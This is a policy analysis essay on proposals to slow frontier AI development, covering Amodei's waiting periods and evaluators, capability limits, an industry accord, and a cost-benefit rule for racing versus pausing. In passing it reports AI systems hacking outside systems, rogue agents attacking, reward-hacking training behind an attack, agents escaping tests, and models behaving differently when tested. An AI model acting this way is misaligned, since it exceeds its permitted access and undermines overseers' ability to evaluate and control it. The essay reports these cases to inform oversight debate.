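In January Amodei already considered AI an existential risk, but he believed that autocracies would simply carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what could go wrong. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

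1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR's staff, the kind of access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
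3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Coordination among companies is harder, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

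Amodei thinks a company can also influence its competitors by adopting safety practices first. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the matter, though it's plausible in an industry that competes so hard for staff. He also admits that Anthropic has more influence if it leads the field, but that leading speeds up everyone else.

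On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
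3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond most existing proposals, because a lab could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model to itself. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives him good reason to want this.

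### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit could be Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own, as the Chinese business site 每经网 reported in *Anthropic CEO提出AI立法五项原则，称已推迟下一代模型训练至少六周* (2026). His proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted alone. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, whereas a law would make them wait too.

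A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as AI research gets faster. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait allows up to six, and a 14-day wait allows up to 26, which is hardly a limit.

The effect is smaller if progress is slower. Suppose a lab normally needs six months for each generation and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait reduces its speed to 93% of normal, a 60-day wait to 75% and a 90-day wait to 67%. The real slowdown would be smaller still, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

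Someone would also have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. A lab could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant on its own, so the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

Anthropic has also moved some technical staff to safety and monitoring, and delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay, of at least six weeks from November to January, is meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Lifland estimates that a delay like this postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both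 could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good deal of business in six weeks while the date when the world gets dangerous AI hardly changes.

### Does Amodei now want a pause?

On 30 November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but on 6 December he backed a global pause that includes China. AsiaOne reported that he doubted China would join but expected such a pause to give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work.

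His view of what is desirable seems to have changed in those six days, though his view of what is feasible barely did. A verified pause that includes China removes his worry about authoritarian states building AI first, but it doesn't affect his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Perhaps in November he meant only a pause without China, in which case "undesirable" was too strong a word.

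Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic than a pause. In this scenario, democracies regulate their own developers and constrain China with export controls and better security. China then limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. This fits the models in which a follower stops out of fear rather than trust. The Chinese government has talked about the dangers of AI but has not announced any limit on the pace of its own developers.

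### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the day Amodei published his five principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on a limit and could pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They would then face a higher limit with stricter requirements. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

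Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the N words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/10 would have a higher, and therefore worse, perplexity of 10.

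Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit doesn't get weaker as algorithms improve, because perplexity falls with better algorithms as well as with more chips.

Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

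Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model practises tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A lab close to its perplexity limit would therefore have a reason to do more reinforcement learning. That could make AI more dangerous, since OpenAI listed training that sometimes rewarded cheating among the causes of the Hugging Face attack.

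A lab could also game the test by mixing the model's predictions equally with random guesses. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct word and so double the perplexity. The model would look much weaker on the test, but its most likely next word would not change.

Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't refute the idea of limits, which could combine perplexity with tests of a model's skill at hacking, biology and AI research. Amodei's waiting period also needs a measure of capability. Whatever the measure, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If the labs judge one another's safeguards, each has an interest in being lenient.

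### How much time can a leader spend?

Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. Some simple arithmetic shows when this is possible.

Suppose America is L months ahead of China, and both countries have been moving at the same speed. If America then slows to a fraction f of China's speed, China gains 1 − f months on America each month and catches up after L/(1 − f) months.

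If America has a six-month lead and moves at half speed (f = 0.5), China catches up after 12 months. America makes six months' progress in that time, so it ends up six months behind where it would have been. If America stops completely (f = 0), China catches up after six months, and America is again six months behind. The total delay always equals the lead, L, because America loses 1 − f months of progress each month for L/(1 − f) months.

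The speed does affect what researchers can do with the time. At half speed, they have a year to study newer models as they appear. With a complete stop, they have only six months and today's models, but they could use all the compute that would have gone into building better ones. Half speed also leaves more time to change plans. After three months at half speed, America would still have a lead of four and a half months, whereas a complete stop would leave it with three.

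America's lead in public models is about seven to nine months, so a slowdown by America alone can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants if China keeps its speed. But China may depend partly on copying American advances. If it does, it slows down when America does:

| Share of its speed China keeps if America stops | China catches up if America moves at half speed | China catches up if America stops | Total delay gained |
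|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months |

If s is the share in the first column, the total delay is L/s. With a seven-month lead, America could gain a year if China would keep no more than 58% of its speed without American advances to copy. To gain two years, the share would have to be 29% or less. Nobody knows the true share. The table's estimates are also too optimistic for the early months, because China could keep copying what America had already done. A country that depended entirely on copying could still catch up with a leader that had stopped, but it couldn't get ahead.

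Export controls and better security can slow China even when America doesn't slow down. Suppose they cut China's speed to 75% of America's normal speed. America could then slow to 75% too and keep its six-month lead indefinitely, gaining three months for safety every year. If it slowed to 50%, China would catch up in 24 months, and America would gain 12 months for safety. If it stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months, and America would gain only those eight months, less than it would eventually gain from either slowdown.

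This is the best argument for Amodei's combination of regulation at home and restrictions on China. Stanton reports that he wants to limit China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, block its remote access to data centres, protect model weights and secrets, and crack down on distillation. But these restrictions make Beijing less likely to trust an invitation to slow down.

### Is pacing too weak?

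Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he considers necessary, even if AI speeds up safety research. To him, Amodei seems to think that good choices at home could nearly remove the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

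Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, moving as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

But the first pause would use up America's lead while diplomats negotiated. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons. If China kept advancing at the same pace, America would have to reach an agreement in about seven months or resume with little or no lead. Lifland's plan is more realistic if much of China's progress depends on American labs, or if Beijing would agree sooner with a pause than with talks alone.

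The AI Futures Project sorts such policies into plans according to how committed the American government is and whether there is an international agreement. Marsh describes the original four:

| Plan | American government | International agreement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strongly committed | Yes, with verification | America and China slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps over ten years |
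| B | Strongly committed | No strong agreement | America builds a lead of at least a year, then "burns" it on safety research done by AI |
| C | Limited involvement | No | A fairly cautious company gathers compute and tries to get far enough ahead to slow down later |
| D | Little or no oversight | No | Companies race, and a handful of their employees work on the risks |

Marsh ranks Plan A well above B, and B above C and D. He seems to think a takeover, by AI or by people using it, is at most half as likely under A as under B. He doesn't offer a calculation for these judgements. The project has since added Plan S, a stricter agreement to delay superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely.

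Plan A was also the one Marsh considered least likely, and he thought C or D would probably happen. Amodei's legislation would move the United States from Plan D towards Plan B, though with less emphasis on a government race for a bigger lead. The coordination with China that he hopes for would be a step towards Plan A.

Marsh is unsure whether helping America race, for example by letting the government consolidate compute, makes Plan A more likely. It could persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, because China would expect to do worse without a deal. But if both countries already wanted an agreement, a stronger American position might make Washington less willing to compromise. It could also frighten China into racing harder.

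He is more confident about preparing to verify an agreement. Besides a chip registry, he wants the government to develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, and to train a few thousand people to install and inspect it. AI companies earn most of their money by running models for customers, so they would resist this much less than an order to unplug their chips. An early agreement could require both countries to be open about their progress and let each other check their large data centres, without setting any limits. This preparation would cost little compared with a race, and the government could use it under any of the plans.

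### Washington's answer

Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, but that objection doesn't apply to a slowdown that uses only part of the lead. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is harder to answer. If the winner takes everything, losing even a few months of the lead could be damaging, because nobody can be sure how large the lead is.

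A slowdown could also hurt the economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will make up as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. He thinks any decision that damages the leading companies' business would probably affect the whole country, which gives a president another reason to avoid a slowdown.

On 29 September, Trump invited the companies to the White House and signed an agreement with them instead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also bears the signatures of Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

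1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

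The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI or how capable its models may become. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, but the signatories don't promise the auditor the same access as an employee.

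Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

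On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's first two layers depend on companies listening to warnings like these. The board committee might have helped if the warnings had reached it, but no outsider could have made OpenAI act on them.

### Who should watch the companies?

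In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't help design the rules for his own industry. Karpf believes that all of the September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Altman did postpone OpenAI's until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private money at the same time.

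Karpf's most useful criticism is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can fine a bank heavily. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the company pays evaluators that much, they depend on its money. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply to work at Anthropic. He thinks the relationship would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

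METR's record is better than this comparison implies, since its unpaid study of the Hugging Face attack included details that embarrassed OpenAI. But Anthropic's redactions from METR's later report support Gyges's point about authority. A law could address both problems by giving evaluators a right to see the evidence and funding them with a tax on all frontier developers.

Amodei now accepts part of this criticism. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. Karpf also accused him of supporting only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. That charge is less convincing now that Amodei wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models, though a company that already follows most of the proposed rules would still find them easier to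 obey than its competitors.

Congress may soon have a chance to write such a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. An override needs two thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote for it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some might, because they have seen that inaction hurt them in the midterm elections.

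Even without a new federal law, regulators could do more. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. States can also pass their own laws, and several have. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. The Trump administration has instead pressed Congress to block state AI laws.

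## How can one choose while so much is uncertain?

A president who has to sign or veto an AI law can't wait for experts to agree on how dangerous AI is. But the president can work out what would have to be true for each policy to be better, and which of those conditions are worth checking first.

### A rule for comparing racing with pausing

Take one state that must choose between racing and pausing. It wants to avoid two disasters, losing control of AI and being at the mercy of a rival that has it. The comparison needs these quantities:

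- p is the chance of lost control. It is p_r if the state races and p_s if it pauses.
- q is the chance that a rival dominates the state. It is q_r if the state races and q_s if it pauses.
- K is how many times worse lost control is than domination.
- D is the cost of delay, such as later medical cures, on the same scale as domination. If D is 0.02, the delay is as bad as two extra percentage points of domination risk.

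If domination counts as a loss of 1, racing has an expected loss of p_r × K + q_r, and pausing has an expected loss of p_s × K + q_s + D. Pausing is better when

(p_r − p_s)K > (q_s − q_r) + D

The left side is what the state gains in safety by pausing, and the right side is what it gives up.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing brings a 15% chance of lost control and a 10% chance of domination, that pausing brings 8% and 30%, and that D is 0.02. Pausing is then better when 0.07K is greater than 0.22, or when K is above about 3.1.

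*The Selfish Moratorium* argues that even a selfish state could prefer to stop, because losing control of AI might be "something categorically worse" than losing a geopolitical contest. Someone who holds that view would set K high in this rule.

A Lowy Institute article describes the opposite reasoning, in which each state treats the shared risk of extinction as fixed and races anyway. That makes sense only if a state's own choice hardly affects the risk. If pausing lowered the chance of lost control from 15% to 14%, K would have to be above 22. But America builds most of the world's leading models, so its choice probably changes the risk by much more than one percentage point.

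### How responses change the answer

In the example so far, the rival carries on as before. The break-even value of K changes a great deal if the rival or other developers respond:

| What happens | Number that changes | Pausing is better if K is above |
|---|---|---|
| The rival carries on as before | None | 3.1 |
| The rival answers restraint with restraint | q_s falls to 0.15 | 1.0 |
| The rival steals each advance, so racing gains little | q_r rises to 0.20 | 1.7 |
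| The rival answers racing by cutting corners | p_r rises to 0.20 | 1.8 |
| An overhang causes a sudden jump after the pause | p_s rises to 0.12 | 7.3 |
| The rival shows restraint, but there is an overhang | q_s falls to 0.15, p_s rises to 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Less careful developers take over the frontier | p_s rises to 0.16 | No value |

A state with a K of 2 should pause in three of these seven cases and race in the other four, even though its values are the same in all of them. In the last case, pausing makes lost control more likely than racing does, so no value of K justifies a pause, and pausing looks worse the more a government fears lost control.

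We have some evidence about how China would respond. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. That would lower q_s. But TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", which makes Beijing less likely to show restraint in return.

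An article in Lawfare compares the two countries to runners at a starting line who could agree to cancel the race. When they are roughly level, each has to take the possibility of losing seriously. Suppose that at parity, racing brings a 30% chance of domination and pausing together only 15%. Pausing together then lowers both risks, so it is better at any value of K. But parity doesn't make pausing alone any safer, because a level rival needs no time to catch up.

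### Adding pacing and war

The same method works for any number of policies. Let w be the chance of war and M how many times worse war is than domination. Each policy has an expected loss of pK + q + wM + D, and the best policy has the smallest loss. With M at 2, an example might look like this:

| Policy | p | q | w | D | Loss at K = 0.5 | Loss at K = 3 | Loss at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
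| Race | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.61 | 1.66 |
| Pace | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Pause alone | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

Racing is best when K is below 0.75, pacing is best when K is between 0.75 and about 5.7, and pausing alone is best above that. If pacing weren't available, the state would switch from racing to pausing at a K of about 2.9.

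Pacing does well here because of the assumption that it provides more than half the safety of a pause while adding a fifth as much domination risk. Critics who think pacing is too weak would reject that assumption. If pacing lowered the chance of lost control only to 14%, it would be no better than racing when K is 3.

A state can't choose a joint pause by itself, but it can offer one. Suppose a joint pause would have a loss of 0.32 at a K of 3, and a state already pacing has a 20% chance of getting its rival to agree. Making the offer would lower its expected loss from 0.52 to 0.48. The offer is worth making unless the attempt adds more than 0.04 to the expected loss, for instance because the rival uses the talks to gain time.

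### What the arithmetic can't settle

Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to rely on the result. In the first example, the break-even K is 2.2 if p_s is 5% and 5.5 if it is 11%. An error of three percentage points in either direction is small compared with the range of specialists' estimates of the danger, which run from under 5% to over 95%. The rule is more useful for finding out why two people disagree, for example whether they differ in their views about China or in the values that K reflects.

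*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' views in a way that fits this rule fairly well. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all the others, so they worry about q. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control, so they worry about p. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without causing either outcome. If they are right, p and q are both close to zero, and the losses from delay are enough to decide against a pause.

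K depends on values that no experiment can measure. If domination would destroy a fifth of what a government cares about and lost control would destroy all of it, K is 5. Some people would choose a much lower number. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan implies a K below 1, and officials who thought that way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

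The answer also depends on whose interests count. The example counts an American victory as no loss, and people in Washington may see it that way. Someone in Brazil might be equally afraid of domination by either country. For that person, American racing doesn't lower the chance of domination, so q_s and q_r are equal and pausing is better whenever K is above about 0.3. Most of the world's people live in neither country, and they would bear the risk of losing control of AI without having voted for anyone who took that risk.

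Irreversible outcomes cause a different problem. Expected loss counts a 10% chance of disaster as a tenth of a disaster. That's reasonable for an insurer with thousands of customers, but humanity can lose control of a superintelligence only once. Some people would therefore set a ceiling and reject any policy with, say, more than a 5% chance of losing control. All three policies in the table would fail that test, so a government would have to look for a fourth. A permanent dictatorship would also be irreversible, and a ceiling on that risk could rule out pausing unilaterally.

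Finally, the rule is designed for one state, but several developers might each apply it. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%.

### Strategic clarity

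Luke Muehlhauser, who led work on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the field lacked "strategic clarity". He meant that people didn't know which intermediate goals, such as stricter regulation, would make a good outcome more likely.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser uses "sign uncertainty" to mean that a policy could do good or harm even if it achieves its goal. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might favour states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time for safety work.

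He showed how much this can matter with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40. The second has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected benefit is only 20. Many people who argue about AI policy treat failure as wasted effort, but the greater danger is that the policy backfires.

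In late 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked specialists about 53 such goals to increase strategic clarity. Of the 229 people who received it, 107 answered. Four years later, well-informed people still disagree, with some recommending racing, others pacing and others pausing.

The usual reply is that waiting for clarity has much the same result as choosing a race with little oversight, because companies keep developing AI at whatever speed the market rewards while a government decides. Amadori and colleagues argue that the uncertainty may clear only when it is too late to act, so governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree.

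That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show which action to take. A hurried pause that lets less careful developers take the lead would be worse than another six months of study. Muehlhauser didn't recommend doing nothing either. He funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, and training for people who might later have to make the decisions.

Muehlhauser's post opens with a case in which preparation helped. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations funded a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who, as Nunn remembered it, built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The senators could move that fast partly because the research had already been done. By 2013, the programme they created had helped former Soviet states eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser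 doesn't claim that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons.

### What is information worth?

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose K is 2, and there is an even chance that the rival would answer a pause with restraint. Using the numbers from the first example:

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Race | 0.40 |
| Pause, and the rival shows restraint | 0.33 |
| Pause, and the rival carries on | 0.48 |

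Without more information, pausing has an average loss of 0.405, slightly more than racing, so the state narrowly prefers to race. If it could find out what the rival would do, it would pause in one case and race in the other, for an average loss of 0.365. The information therefore reduces the average loss by 0.035, which is more than the loss from delay in this example. At a K of 10, the state should pause whatever the rival would do, so the same information doesn't reduce the loss at all. A government that finds the choice close should therefore spend a lot on intelligence, talks and small trial agreements.

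Tests of the AI itself can be just as valuable. Bostrom (2026) models a decision-maker who begins with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and can test the system repeatedly. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. If the system stays the same between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20% and three passes lower it to 9%, while failing the first test raises it to 80%.

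Bostrom concludes that the best plan in such a situation is a policy that responds to evidence, which a fixed date cannot do. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thinks pacing means giving labs "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. But the tests in Bostrom's model identify a terrible system much more easily than they distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and a difference of that size can determine whether racing or pausing is the better policy.

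### Keeping options open

A government can respond to evidence only if it still has a choice when the evidence arrives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that society "may need the option to buy time". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for buying time, because they don't yet exist. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

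The companies had already said much the same. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI, according to Pigman's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Days later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

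Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses the difference between slowing down now and preparing to be able to do so later. People who disagree about slowing down now can agree about preparing, which probably explains why so many senior people signed the letter. But companies could easily satisfy its request without slowing down, by spending two years developing tools for a pause while they build the systems that make one necessary.

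Options can also expire. A government can pause alone only while it has a lead, and a compute limit gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve. The longer a government races, the less time it has left in which it could stop safely, but if it pauses alone for too long, it loses its chance of winning a race later. Pacing keeps both options open for longer, but not indefinitely.

### Steps that help under either policy

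In Cold Takes, Karnofsky listed "robustly helpful actions" that made sense to him whether competition or caution mattered more, including technical safety research and work on strategic clarity. A government can take such actions before deciding which matters more, but each of them can still backfire.

**Protecting models from theft** helps a racing state keep its lead for longer and makes waiting less risky for a pausing state. If better security lowered the chance of domination during a pause from 30% to 20%, the break-even K in the first example would fall from 3.1 to 1.7. The strongest objection is that a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing has more reason to attack. Tight security also makes it harder for outsiders to see what a lab is doing.

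**Safety research** lowers the chance of losing control of AI under both policies. Rendall and colleagues think joint research with China might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it. They also warn that apparent success could make people complacent. The arithmetic partly supports that worry. If research halved the risk under both policies, from 15% to 7.5% and from 8% to 4%, the break-even K would double to 6.3. Everyone would be safer, but racing would look better by comparison, and a government might then speed up and undo some of the safety gain.

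A government that wants a joint pause needs verification technology, and one that wants to race may need it later to make a deal from a position of strength. The strongest objection to developing it is that better algorithms could make it out of date by the time it is ready.

Crisis communication between leaders could stop an accident from becoming a war, whichever country is ahead in AI, though a leader might believe a reassuring lie. A hotline is easy to set up, but two governments can use one to show that they are acting on AI risk while they avoid any limit on their own developers.

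Protecting models from theft seems the most useful of the four right now, because theft can erase any lead, and the lead gives America the time to do anything else.

### What should change the decision?

A decision-maker who settles in advance which observations would matter is less likely to explain them away later. Some of the most useful ones concern China's reaction to an American slowdown or to an offer of mutual limits. Others would also change one of the numbers in the rule:

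| Observation | What it changes | Which policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep escaping from tests after labs have fixed the known faults | p_r rises | Pausing |
| Researchers correctly predict how stronger models will behave before training them | p_r falls | Racing |
| Months of safety work on existing models produce little | p_s moves closer to p_r | Racing |
| Chinese progress slows sharply after a crackdown on copying | q_s falls | Pausing |
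| American and Chinese inspectors complete a trial in working data centres | q_s falls | Pausing together |
| An American government uses the race to escape the courts and Congress | Winning is worth less | Pausing |
| Only the newest models produce important medical advances | D rises | Racing |

Other observations raise the stakes without favouring either policy. If AI research speeds up further, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests it might, developers have less time to notice mistakes, so p_r rises. A lag of a few months also becomes a larger gap in capability, so q_s rises too. Proof that AI could disable a nuclear deterrent would make a Chinese lead more frightening, but it would also make an American race more provocative. Both cases strengthen the argument for a joint pause, but may not make it easier to choose between racing and pausing alone.

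A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for five years would still be 77%. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail. They also note that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good test results are less reassuring than they seem.

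Decision-makers sometimes change course when the evidence changes, as Amodei did after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September two leading labs had paused some training because of attacks by rogue agents. But they acted after the attacks, and each decided for itself how long to wait. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time, partly because of market pressure. A threshold that a legislature sets before the next incident would be harder for a company to move when a competitor is about to release a better model.
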